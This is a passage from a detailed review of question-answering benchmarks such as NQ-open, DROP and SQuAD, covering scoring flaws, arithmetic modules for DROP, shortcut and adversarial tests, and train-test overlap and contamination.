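The flat scores are also less informative about the models than they seem. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers to about 300 NQ-open questions by hand. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored about 13 percent on exact match without examples, but people judged about 71 percent of the same answers correct.

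Across all the systems tested, more than half of the correct answers that string matching rejected meant the same as a reference answer. For example, a model might give a person's full name where the annotator marked only a surname, or reply in a sentence. Other rejected answers were correct but missing from the reference list.

Exact match also ranked the systems differently than human judgment did. By human judgment, InstructGPT with a few examples was the best system in the comparison, ahead of systems that searched Wikipedia and had trained on the benchmark. Those systems had learned how annotators tend to phrase an answer, which raised their exact-match scores. On this sample, a system could lead by 20 points in exact match without giving more correct answers.

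Kamalloo and colleagues found no good automatic replacement. The automatic judges they tried often missed false statements in long answers. Ho and colleagues later got more encouraging results with a language-model judge, but their questions came with a passage, which makes invented details easier to catch.

Better matching would not help when the reference answers omit a correct one. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found in *AmbigQA* that more than half of the NQ-open questions were ambiguous. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out could refer to its London premiere or its general release 12 days later. If the annotators recorded only one of these dates, a system that gives the other gets no credit.

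Other answers depend on when or where someone asks the question. Zhang and Choi (2021) estimated in *SituatedQA* that this is true of about 16.5 percent of NQ-open questions. For example, the reference answer to a question about the latest season of a television series may have been right in 2018 and wrong a year later, so a model with more recent knowledge can be marked wrong for giving the current answer.

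### Why the scores level off below 100

The effect of these problems on a score is easy to estimate. Let A be the share of questions that a system answers correctly, and m the share of those correct answers that match a reference. If wrong answers almost never match, then

exact match ≈ A × m

Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT answered about 71% of questions correctly but scored only about 13 on exact match, so roughly 18% of its correct answers counted as exact matches. A model that phrased its answers the same way and was always right would score only about 18 on exact match.

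Now suppose that a system answers more briefly. For 15 percent of the questions, a good answer can't match the reference because the reference is outdated or reflects a different reading of the question. For the rest, string matching accepts 80 percent of correct answers. The highest possible exact-match score would then be 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent. If the system improved from 80 to 90 percent correct, its exact match would rise by only 6.8 points, from 54.4 to 61.2 percent.

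These percentages are only an illustration, and the real ceiling differs between systems. Training on the benchmark raises m because a system learns how long answers usually are and how annotators tend to interpret ambiguous questions. Overlap between training and test questions can also raise a score. A language model given five examples learns less about annotators' habits, so its ceiling is probably lower.

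Scores near 40 for language models could therefore reflect failures to recall facts, correct answers worded differently from the references, poor reference answers, or a mix of these, and exact match can't distinguish between them. Kamalloo and colleagues' hand-checked sample suggests that wording accounted for much of InstructGPT's shortfall, but newer models would need similar checks to show how much of the 2024 and 2025 plateau has the same cause.

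## How fast did DROP scores rise?

The best F1 on DROP's hidden test set rose from 47.0 to 79.9 in the five months after the benchmark's release. The best system described in a paper reached 89.1 in April 2022, compared with a human score of 96.4. Large language models given a few worked examples rose from 36.5 in 2020 to 85.0 in 2023. In mid-2026, the highest F1 listed on one results tracker was 92.2.

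### Why marking a span was not enough

Dua and colleagues first tested BERT the way researchers used it on SQuAD, by having it mark a span of text as the answer, and it scored 32.7 F1. On development questions with numerical answers, which make up 62 percent of the development set, it scored only 14.8. Its score on the whole development set was 33.4, so it must have averaged about 64 on the other questions. BERT could read the passages fairly well, but marking spans gave it no way to produce many of the answers.

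Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, found that the reference answer appears in the question or passage for 43,657 of the 77,409 training questions, or 56.4 percent. A model that can only mark spans of text could answer only these questions. Some of the matches are probably accidents. If the answer is the 3 touchdowns a team scored, and the passage also mentions a 3-yard run, the model trains on the wrong 3.

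The researchers then tested their own system, MTMSN, repeatedly, allowing it more types of answer each time. Every version used BERT-base to read the text.

| Kinds of answer the model could give | Training questions covered | Development F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spans only | 56.4% | 38.9 |
| Also sums and differences | 91.7% | 59.2 |
| Also counts | 94.4% | 63.6 |
| Also 100 minus a number | 97.9% | 72.8 |

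The DROP score rose from 38.9 to 72.8 with the same pretrained model. The gain came from giving the model more ways to answer, which let it learn from more of the training questions.

### Plus, minus or zero

Dua and colleagues had taken the first step in this direction when they released DROP. Their system, NAQANet, starts from the attention reader QANet and replaces its single output with four modules:

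- One marks a span in the passage.
- One marks a span in the question, which helps with questions such as "Which group is larger: German or Irish?"
- One answers counting questions by choosing a number from 0 to 9. It picks the number directly, without listing the things it counts.
- One does arithmetic by giving every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, and adding up the result.

A classifier decides which module's answer to use.

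Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NumNet*, give an example that shows how the arithmetic module works. In a Minnesota Vikings game, Ryan Longwell kicked field goals of 26, 22 and 19 yards. The question is how many more yards his longest was than his second longest. Suppose the module assigns these probabilities (the figures are invented, and the passage's other numbers all get a zero):

| Number | Plus | Minus | Zero |
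|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 22 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 19 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The most probable signs give the correct answer, 26 − 22 = 4, with a probability of 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.32. But the module chooses each sign separately, so it also gives a probability of 0.21 to 26 − 22 − 19 = −15, although the difference between a longer field goal and a shorter one can't be negative. Ran and colleagues' improved version of NAQANet actually answered 26 − 19 = 7.

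DROP's training data contains the answer 4 but not the calculation. The training program therefore searches for every span, count and sum that produces the reference answer, and raises their combined probability:

P(answer) = Σ P(module) × P(answer | module)

This search can also reward a calculation that gives the right number by coincidence. It needs far more computation as the count of numbers grows, because three numbers allow 27 combinations of signs and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Hu and colleagues considered sums of at most three numbers.

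NAQANet scored 47.0 on the test set, compared with 28.4 for the original QANet. Neither model used a pretrained transformer, so the gain of almost 19 points came from NAQANet's new modules.

### Filling the gaps in the modules

NAQANet's modules still had large gaps, and closing them produced some of the biggest gains on DROP. For example, a census passage says that 22.5 percent of residents were German, and the question asks what percentage were not. The answer is 100 − 22.5 = 77.5, but a module that can only combine numbers from the passage can't compute it, because 100 isn't in the passage.

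MTMSN, which Hu and colleagues published in August 2019, has a separate module for subtracting a number from 100 even when 100 is missing from the passage. Without this module, the large version's development score fell from 80.5 to 70.9. Ran and colleagues independently solved the same problem by adding the number 100 to every passage, and their improved NAQANet lost 9.2 points without it.

The original NAQANet also handled only whole numbers. Ran and colleagues' version, NAQANet+, could read decimals, which raised its score by another 13.3 points. It reached 64.3 on the test set, 17 points above the original's 47.0, also without a pretrained transformer. The original's score was a low starting point, like match-LSTM's first score on NewsQA.

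MTMSN also gained 2.1 points from being able to return a list of spans. It gained 1.8 points from keeping the three most promising sums and scoring each one as a whole, which lets it reject a nonsensical result like −15.

NumNet, which Ran and colleagues built on NAQANet+, adds information about how the numbers compare in size. It makes a graph with a node for each number in the question and passage, and connects the nodes with two kinds of arrow, one for "greater than" and one for "less than or equal to". Each node updates its vector from its neighbors' vectors three times, so the vector for 22 can encode, for example, that a 22-yard field goal is the second longest. The model scored 68.0 on the development set with the ordered graph and 65.2 with a graph that left out the ordering.

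NumNet's graph contains only numbers that appear in the text. The model failed on a question about whether a county had more people aged 40 and over or 19 and under, because answering it required adding up several age groups and comparing the totals.

### Learning arithmetic from artificial text

MTMSN and NumNet do arithmetic in a module outside the network that reads the text. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, tried to teach arithmetic to the network itself. Their model, GenBERT, has no counting or arithmetic module. It can select spans of text as answers, and it generates all other answers one token at a time. After training on DROP alone, it scored 49.3 on the development set.

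For training, Geva and colleagues then generated one million bare arithmetic problems, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, and 2.5 million questions about short artificial passages. In one passage, a commander recruits 1949 Polish families and a householder recruits 1996 Japanese families, and the question is how many more Japanese families than Polish ones were recruited.

GenBERT was trained on this material before DROP, while also learning to fill in blanks in ordinary text to preserve its language ability. Its development score rose to 68.2 with the bare problems alone, 67.8 with the passages alone, and 72.3 with both. MTMSN scored 72.8 using arithmetic modules and the same size of BERT, so the extra training replaced most of what those modules contributed. GenBERT's SQuAD score stayed at BERT's level of 88.6.

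The practice worked only after Geva and colleagues gave each digit its own token. With BERT's usual word pieces, GenBERT never learned to solve the bare problems.

*Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) points out that GenBERT's artificial training passages closely resemble DROP's. Both cover football and history, with similar vocabulary, the same operations and numbers of similar size. On three sets of school arithmetic problems that it had not trained on, GenBERT got only 22 to 28 percent right, and it failed completely on problems that needed more than three numbers.

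### The last points on the hidden test

Later systems added information about what the numbers mean. In one DROP passage, people aged 10 to 19 make up 13.0 percent of a town and people in their twenties make up 14.3 percent. To find the difference, NumNet+, a successor to NumNet that uses RoBERTa to encode text, calculated 19 − 13.0 − 10 = −4, mixing ages with percentages.

*Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced QDGAT to prevent such errors. Its graph connects numbers of the same type, such as dates, percentages or yards, and links each number to the names in its sentence. QDGAT's answer was 14.3 − 13.0 = 1.3.

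*OPERA* (2022) describes a system that first estimates which operations a question requires. For a question about the total yards of touchdown passes, NumNet+ and QDGAT both processed "how many" as counting and answered 0. OPERA identified the operation as addition and answered 23 + 40 + 10 = 73.

The table gives hidden-test scores, all computed by the same program on the same questions. The last column shows progress from NAQANet's score toward the human score.

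| Date | System | Pretrained transformer | EM | F1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | BERT as a span marker | BERT | 29.5 | 32.7 | |
| March 2019 | NAQANet | None | 44.1 | 47.0 | 0% |
| August 2019 | MTMSN | BERT-large | 75.9 | 79.9 | 67% |
| October 2019 | NAQANet+ | None | 60.8 | 64.3 | 35% |
| October 2019 | NumNet | None | 64.6 | 68.0 | 42% |
| April 2020 | GenBERT | BERT-base | 68.6 | 72.4 | 51% |
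| By September 2020 | NumNet+ | RoBERTa-large | 81.5 | 84.8 | 77% |
| September 2020 | QDGAT | RoBERTa-large | 83.2 | 86.4 | 80% |
| September 2020 | QDGAT, ensemble of three | RoBERTa-large | 85.5 | 88.4 | 84% |
| April 2022 | OPERA | ALBERT | 84.7 | 87.8 | 83% |
| April 2022 | OPERA, ensemble of seven | ALBERT | 86.3 | 89.1 | 85% |
| 2019 | People (560 questions) | | 94.1 | 96.4 | 100% |

MTMSN closed two-thirds of the gap in five months. Later models closed another 17% of the original gap over the next thirteen months, and less than 2% more in the nineteen months after that.

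The plateau may have started earlier than these papers suggest. Wizwand's *Question Answering on DROP*, a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, lists an ALBERT system at 89.1 in May 2020. If that entry is right, the highest known score barely changed for two years.

One paper, *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2021), states that some models on the leaderboard had reached human parity in F1 but were not public. It gives no names or figures, and OPERA's ensemble was still 7.3 points below the human score seven months later, so this is weak evidence that any system matched that score. New submissions can't settle the question, because Ai2, which hosts the leaderboard, announced that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and stop accepting entries.

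### Better reading or better arithmetic?

Several of these systems form pairs with similar output modules but different networks to process the text. Comparing development scores within each pair gives a rough idea of how much pretraining contributed.

| Output | Without a pretrained transformer | With one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans only | QANet, 30.4 | BERT, 33.4 | 2.9 |
| NAQANet's modules | NAQANet, 49.2 | NABERT-large, 67.4 | 18.1 |
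| NumNet's modules | NumNet, 68.3 | NumNet+, 84.4 | 16.1 |

Pretraining added only 3 points when the system could only select spans of text, but 16 to 18 points once it could also calculate. Even if a model interprets a question about a difference correctly, it can't answer it without subtracting. DROP scores rose so quickly in 2019 because researchers supplied pretraining and arithmetic within a few months of each other.

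The last row slightly overstates the effect of pretraining, because NumNet+ can also return lists of spans, which NumNet cannot. NABERT-large, which Hu and colleagues built for comparison, uses the same pretrained network as MTMSN, an improved BERT-large released after the original. MTMSN scored 13.2 points higher on the development set, and nearly all of that lead came from answers that are numbers or lists. On single-span answers, it led by only 2.2 points.

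By 2020, no single change added more than a point or two. QDGAT's graph improved on NumNet+ by 1.4 points on the development set. More careful data preparation and a RoBERTa already trained on SQuAD together added 1.2 points on the test set, and combining three models added 0.8. In OPERA, replacing RoBERTa with ALBERT added 1.0 point, the module that estimates operations added about 0.8, and an ensemble of seven models added 1.3. A score near 88 on 9,622 questions has a standard error of at most 0.3 points, so most of these gains are probably real, but they are small compared with those of 2019.

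### Language models with a few examples

A specialized system such as QDGAT trains on more than 77,000 DROP questions, while a large language model gets only a few in its prompt and has no module for sums, counts or lists.

HyperAI's *Question Answering On Drop Test* lists an F1 of 36.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, only a few points above BERT when used to mark answer spans. Three years later, general models had caught up with most of the specialized ones. *Question Answering on DROP Test*, an archived table from the results site Papers with Code, lists 80.9 for GPT-4 and 85.0 for Google's PaLM 2. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had passed MTMSN. The later scores in this table come from Codesota, another tracker.

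| Date | Model | Worked examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 175B | 32 (unconfirmed) | 36.5 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3 | 80.9 |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | A few | 85.0 |
| 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01 | Not listed | 87.8 |
| 2026 | HRM-Text-1B | Not listed | 82.3 |

These scores are less comparable with one another than the hidden-test scores are. Some trackers list them under "DROP Test", but most are probably development scores, because DROP's test answers are hidden. Using development scores matters little in itself, since the specialized systems' development and test scores differ by less than a point from MTMSN onward.

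The choice of reference answers matters more. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues accepted only the main annotator's answer instead of any annotator's, four published models scored 3.5 to 5.6 points lower on the development set than in their original papers. MTMSN, for example, fell from 80.5 to 75.0. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differ by a similar amount, so a lead of a few points between models from different reports is weak evidence that one is better unless both used the same references, prompt and clean-up rules.

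The scores that Liu and colleagues measured on the MRQA version, which has no arithmetic, belong in neither table.

### The scoring fault at Hugging Face

In 2023, scoring rules alone pushed most models' DROP scores below 10. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had added DROP to its public ranking of open language models. It ran the test with a benchmarking program from EleutherAI, a research group. Three weeks later, Hugging Face staff investigated the low scores, and the company's *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes their findings.

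The first fault was in how the program cleaned up numbers. It turns both the reference "10" and a model's "10" into "10.0" before comparing them. But language models often put a line break after the answer and then write another example like those in the prompt. One model answered 10, skipped a line and began a new passage about a census. The program split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and the next word, "Passage", as one item and did not recognize a number. The reference became "10.0" but the model's answer stayed "10", so a correct response scored zero.

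The second fault was that the program ended each answer at the first full stop. This cut 12.25 down to 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. The same rule let a model that answered with a whole number keep writing until the end of its next sentence. In the census example, this added six words to the comparison, so even if the 10 had matched, precision would have been 1/7 and F1 only 0.25. Better models tended to follow the prompt's format more closely, so some of them lost more points than weaker ones.

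As a test, Hugging Face cut the existing answers off at the first line break and rescored them. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which suggests that the faults had hidden real differences between models. But this shortcut could not restore the lost decimals. A full repair required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the original update had already used eight years of processor time, much of it for DROP.

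EleutherAI's program followed DROP's official scoring code very closely, so correcting it would have meant creating a new version of the benchmark's rules, which date from 2019, when systems returned only an answer. Hugging Face removed DROP from its Open LLM Leaderboard pending a new version. The leaderboard's second edition used six other tests, which a user lists in the forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*.

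### Who still reports DROP?

In June 2026, Wizwand listed a best F1 of 92.2, 4.2 points below the human score. It also listed 96.42 as the best F1 on the test set, but this matches the human score of DROP's creators to two decimal places and is almost certainly theirs. A third entry, 92.28, is for "accuracy", which is not one of DROP's official measures. No known system score exceeds 96.4.

The trackers list different leading systems and omit some results. Wizwand lists the QDGAT ensemble's 88.1 from 2020 as the best development-set F1, although OPERA's ensemble later reached 89.4. The true record could therefore be somewhat higher than 92.2.

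In May 2026, LLM Stats ranked 29 language models on DROP, and DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, came first. Its place at the top of the list suggests that developers of leading models had mostly stopped publishing DROP scores. The published scores therefore do not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

Other developers still use the benchmark. Codesota's list includes Apertus-70B-Instruct and HRM-Text-1B, which, judging by its name, has about one billion parameters. HRM-Text-1B scored 82.3, slightly higher than GPT-4 had three years earlier, though the test conditions may have differed.

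Researchers also use DROP to compare training methods on small models. Wizwand lists February 2026 results for a method called PerCE and a baseline, CE, which is presumably ordinary cross-entropy training. Qwen3-4B scored 62.0 with CE and 66.0 with PerCE, while Llama3-8B scored 56.8 with CE and 61.2 with PerCE. All four scores are well below MTMSN's from 2019, so a better training method still has plenty of room to raise them.

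## Do higher scores mean better reading?

A system can gain points on a reading benchmark without reading any better, for example by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question or by repeating an answer it saw in training. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts by altering test questions, hiding part of the input and writing new questions for old systems. Their results suggest that much of the rise in scores came from better reading, but that a system that matches people on a benchmark can still be much less reliable than people at reading other kinds of text.

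### Sentences added to mislead

By 2017 the best SQuAD system scored 84.7 F1, against 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested 16 published models by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. They made it in four steps:

1. Change the meaning of the question by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television becomes one about NBC and foreign television.
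2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two by rule into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers fix the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the correct answer.

On 1,000 development questions, the models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This version of the test tries up to five added sentences on each model and keeps the one that lowers the score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the average was still only 46.6. People's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on the random version, so the added sentences had not made the questions much harder for people.

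Models with higher SQuAD scores did not reliably score higher on the harsh version. The DCR model scored 69.3 on the original questions and 37.8 on the harsh version, while an ensemble of BiDAF models scored 80.0 and 34.2. The two Mnemonic Reader models did best on the harsh version, at about 46, although several other models had higher SQuAD scores.

Real paragraphs seldom contain such near misses, so the test measures a worst case. But word overlap alone usually finds the right sentence on SQuAD, as Trischler and colleagues had shown, so training on it does little to teach a model a more careful method. All 16 models also predate BERT and come from the start of the rise in scores, so the experiment can't show what pretraining changed.

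### Hiding the question or the passage

If a system can answer without the question or without the passage, its score overstates how much it reads. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested several benchmarks for this by pairing passages with random questions, or by replacing the passage with gibberish that still contained the possible answers.

On some benchmarks, a model can do as well without the passage as with it. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next one. One model filled in missing verbs correctly 52.5 percent of the time with the 20 sentences and 55.7 percent without them. Scores on SQuAD depended much more on having both the passage and the question. QANet scored 79.1 F1 with both, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question.

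Dua and colleagues ran a similar check on DROP before releasing it. QANet scored 8.6 F1 with only the question and 2.3 with only the paragraph, compared with 28.4 with both. The question alone helps because some DROP questions name the candidates, as in "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?" The check did not test guessing numbers, because this version of QANet could only select text. The most frequent answer to DROP's "how many" questions is 2, so a later system with a counting module could have gained some points by guessing.

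Natural Questions has a larger shortcut, because Wikipedia articles usually open with a summary. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that returning the first paragraph for every question scored 28.3 F1 on long answers. That is about half the score of their best trained baseline (55.0), but far below the 79.8 that Poolingformer reached in 2021.

These checks catch only crude shortcuts. A system that matches words between question and passage needs to see both, so it would pass.

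### Small edits that change the answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, looked for subtler shortcuts. A contrast set is a small group of near-copies of a test question, which experts edit so that the correct answer usually changes. Suppose a model has learned that the event mentioned first in a passage usually happened first. It will do well on ordinary DROP questions about the order of events, because the passages mostly follow that pattern. If an expert swaps the dates, the model will give the same answer and be wrong.

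The researchers, who included several of DROP's creators, wrote 947 edited DROP questions in 623 sets. They added reasoning steps, reversed part of a question's meaning (by changing "shortest" to "longest", for example) or changed the order of events. MTMSN, the BERT-based system with arithmetic modules, scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions. It scored 67.5 on questions with extra reasoning steps and 47.3 on those with reordered events, so it had more trouble working out which of two events came first than doing harder arithmetic.

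Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every question right, including the original. MTMSN scored 39.0 percent. Consistency is low partly because it requires several correct answers at once. A set has about 2.5 questions on average, so a model that was right 90 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would be consistent on only about 77 percent of sets. The same calculation gives about 32 percent for MTMSN if its two F1 scores are treated as chances of being right, so its consistency adds little evidence beyond the fall in F1.

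The edited questions may be harder than the originals. To test this, Gardner and colleagues answered original and edited questions from four other datasets, with nobody answering questions they had written. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions. The largest fall was on Quoref, which tests understanding of what pronouns and other expressions refer to, and where the model's score fell by 15.1 points. They did not run this test for DROP, so added difficulty could account for some of MTMSN's 25.7-point loss, though probably not most of it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues reached a similar view of the leading DROP systems in a controlled study, and concluded that the standard scores can't measure progress in numerical reasoning.

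### Repeated questions in Natural Questions

In Natural Questions, 79 percent of the Wikipedia pages in the development set also appear in the training set. A program that used this overlap by copying each page's most frequent training annotation scored only 25.2 F1 on long answers. A trained network could exploit familiar pages in less obvious ways, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave no separate scores for pages absent from the training set.

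NQ-open, the version of Natural Questions without a page, has a more serious problem, which is overlap between its test and training sets. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 63.6 percent of its test questions have an answer that also appears as an answer in the training set. They also compared each of 1,000 test questions with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, and for 32.5 percent they found a paraphrase with the same answer. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set with "does" in place of "plays". Across the three datasets they studied, about four in five of the repeated questions they examined differed from a training question by only a word or two.

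The table gives exact match on each part of the test. T5-11B and BART are pretrained models that answer from memory after training on the benchmark's questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
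| Copying from the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than a program that copies answers, and more than four-fifths of its score came from repeated questions, compared with a little under half of Fusion-in-Decoder's. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to recur in training, so the questions in the last column tend to have rarer answers. Those questions would be harder anyway, so memory explains only part of the difference between the columns.

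The overlap inflates these two search systems' scores much more than the progress between them. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 10.1 points higher than DPR overall. The gain was only 1.9 points on repeated questions, compared with 15.2 on questions with nothing repeated. When the groups are weighted by size, more than nine-tenths of the improvement came from questions the systems had not seen in training.

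### New questions for old systems

SQuAD provides the best evidence that the rise in scores was real. Teams had submitted their systems as code, so years later researchers could test them on questions written after the systems were built. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 leaderboard entries this way.

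They built four new test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The first used Wikipedia articles from the same list SQuAD's articles came from, but none that appear in SQuAD's training or development sets. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers kept everything else as close to the original as they could, including the crowdworkers' instructions, screens and inflation-adjusted pay. They also matched the lengths of the passages. Differences between the new sets should therefore come mainly from the kind of text.

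Using the fresh Wikipedia questions, Miller and colleagues found no sign that four years of leaderboard submissions had tuned the best systems to the particular questions in SQuAD's hidden test set. If they had, the newest systems should have lost the most on the fresh questions, and their scores there should have leveled off. F1 changed by only 1.5 points on average, and the systems' ranking stayed nearly the same. The top systems did lose slightly more than the weak ones, but people also lost more than the weak systems.

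| F1 | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

The human scores in the last row are the researchers' own. They answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practicing on 500 training examples. Their score is a high bar, like the one DROP's creators set.

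Other kinds of text caused much larger losses. Systems lost an average of 3.8 points on news, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Miller and colleagues found that differences in the types of answer, the similarity of wording between question and passage, and the amount of reasoning needed explained only a small part of the losses.

SQuAD scores still predicted which systems would do well on other kinds of text. A straight line fitted to the SQuAD scores accounted for 97 percent of the variation in scores on news and 89 percent on Amazon reviews. BERT-large ranked eighth on both SQuAD and the Amazon set. XLNet, a pretrained transformer that ranked first on SQuAD, was one exception. It fell to fifth on Amazon reviews and lost nearly 10 points on news, far more than similar systems did.

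The improvement was also large on unfamiliar text. BERT-large beat BiDAF by 15.5 points on SQuAD and by 24.6 on Amazon reviews, which neither system had been fine-tuned on. The gain on Amazon reviews was larger partly because BiDAF's score there was lower to begin with. BERT-large's error was 68 percent lower than BiDAF's on SQuAD and 56 percent lower on Amazon reviews, so by this measure the improvement was somewhat smaller on the unfamiliar text.

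XLNet and the researchers both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but the researchers scored 10.4 points higher on Amazon reviews, so equal scores on one benchmark did not mean equal ability to read other text. Training on more varied questions helped in some cases. The best MRQA contest entry that Miller and colleagues tested had trained on several datasets, and it beat every SQuAD system on Reddit and Amazon text but still scored well below people.

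### Have language models already seen the tests?

A large language model may also be able to answer a test question without reading the passage, if it has memorized the question and its answer. These models train on text from the web, where copies of benchmarks circulate.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 46 terabytes of text for test items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80 percent of the pieces occurred in the text. Of 1,000 sampled SQuAD items, 40.1 percent were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of filtered web pages, but only 2.8 percent were in an older collection called the Pile. In two web crawls from early 2025, the rates were 2.7 and 33.0 percent, so exposure to test items depends heavily on which pages a crawl includes.

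The 40.1 percent doesn't show that the model saw the questions or learned which words answer them, because for reading benchmarks Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many sites copy, and the test gives the model the passage anyway. The 24 benchmarks also didn't include NewsQA, Natural Questions or DROP.

*HRM-Text* (2026), which introduced the small HRM-Text-1B model, compares the model's scores on DROP questions that do and do not overlap with its training text. Overlap had a statistically significant effect on the score when it was defined as 13 matching tokens in a row, but not when it was defined as 20. The model scored 81.1 on 5,904 questions with no overlap and 82.3 overall. If the full set was DROP's 9,536 development questions, the remaining questions averaged about 84. This kind of leakage could therefore explain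 about one point of the model's score, which is small compared with the 45-point gap between GPT-3 and HRM-Text-1B.

Such searches miss reworded questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a scan of all their training data against 208 benchmarks and acknowledges that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Lewis and colleagues needed people to find the paraphrases in NQ-open, which made up a third of the test. The highest contamination rate in the K2-Horizon data was 0.026 percent of documents, but in a collection of a billion documents that would be 260,000, more than enough to hold a whole benchmark. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of the leading commercial models.

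### Do recent models still fail altered passages?

*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced benchmark passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history, which were not designed to mislead models, and kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the new text. On SQuAD, BERT and 15 related models lost at most 1 percent of their F1. This test is milder than Jia and Liang's, but it suggests that ordinary rewriting barely lowers fine-tuned models' scores.

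The researchers then tested newer models on 234 SQuAD questions that the older models had gotten wrong because of the edits. GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version, answered 93.2 percent correctly with the original passages and 85.9 percent with the edited ones. Some of that drop may be due to faulty edits. When annotators reviewed 210 edited passages that had misled the older models on SQuAD 2.0, they judged that 14 percent no longer supported the reference answer. If the 234 questions include a similar share, even a perfect reader would have scored lower on the edited passages.

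The losses on DROP were much larger. Thirteen open models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters lost an average of 22 percent of their score, with a range of 8 to 43 percent. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of weak numerical reasoning, but their method suits DROP poorly. An edit can make the reference answer wrong by changing what a number counts, even if the number itself stays in the passage, or by changing one of the figures needed for a sum. Wu and colleagues had people check the edited SQuAD passages but not the DROP ones. They also counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer anywhere, which is a loose rule when the answer is a single digit. The result is therefore reason only to suspect that small models' DROP scores are fragile. There seems to be no similar test of a leading 2026 model on these datasets.

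### Which gains survive?

The gains on extractive questions hold up best when systems are retested. When SQuAD systems were tested on new questions and on three unfamiliar kinds of text, BERT and its successors kept most of their lead over the attention readers. Nobody seems to have built a new test set for NewsQA in the same way, but the SQuAD results probably apply to it, because systems' scores on the two benchmarks are closely correlated and the systems lost little on New York Times articles. On NQ-open, the improvement from DPR to Fusion-in-Decoder remains after repeated questions are removed, but models that answer from memory lose much of their score.

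It is less certain whether higher DROP scores mean better reading. MTMSN scored 54.2 on the edited questions, higher than NAQANet's 47.0 on the ordinary test, so some of the early rise must have come from more than learning DROP's patterns. Measuring how much would require a NAQANet score on the edited questions, but Gardner and colleagues tested only MTMSN. The later gains, from 79.9 to 89.1, have not been checked this way.

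This evidence weakens claims of human parity most, because people lost a few points when the text changed or a misleading sentence appeared, while systems with similar or slightly lower scores lost several times as many. A system that reaches the human score on NewsQA or Natural Questions has matched people on those questions, but its score is a poor guide to how it would compare with them on other kinds of text.

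## When can a benchmark no longer tell systems apart?

A benchmark ranks two systems reliably only if the gap between their scores is larger than the errors in those scores. Those errors have two main sources. A test contains only a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, so chance affects every score (sampling error). Some reference answers are also wrong or incomplete, so the scoring program marks some correct responses wrong (label error). Adding more questions of the same kind reduces sampling error but not label error.

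### How large is sampling error?

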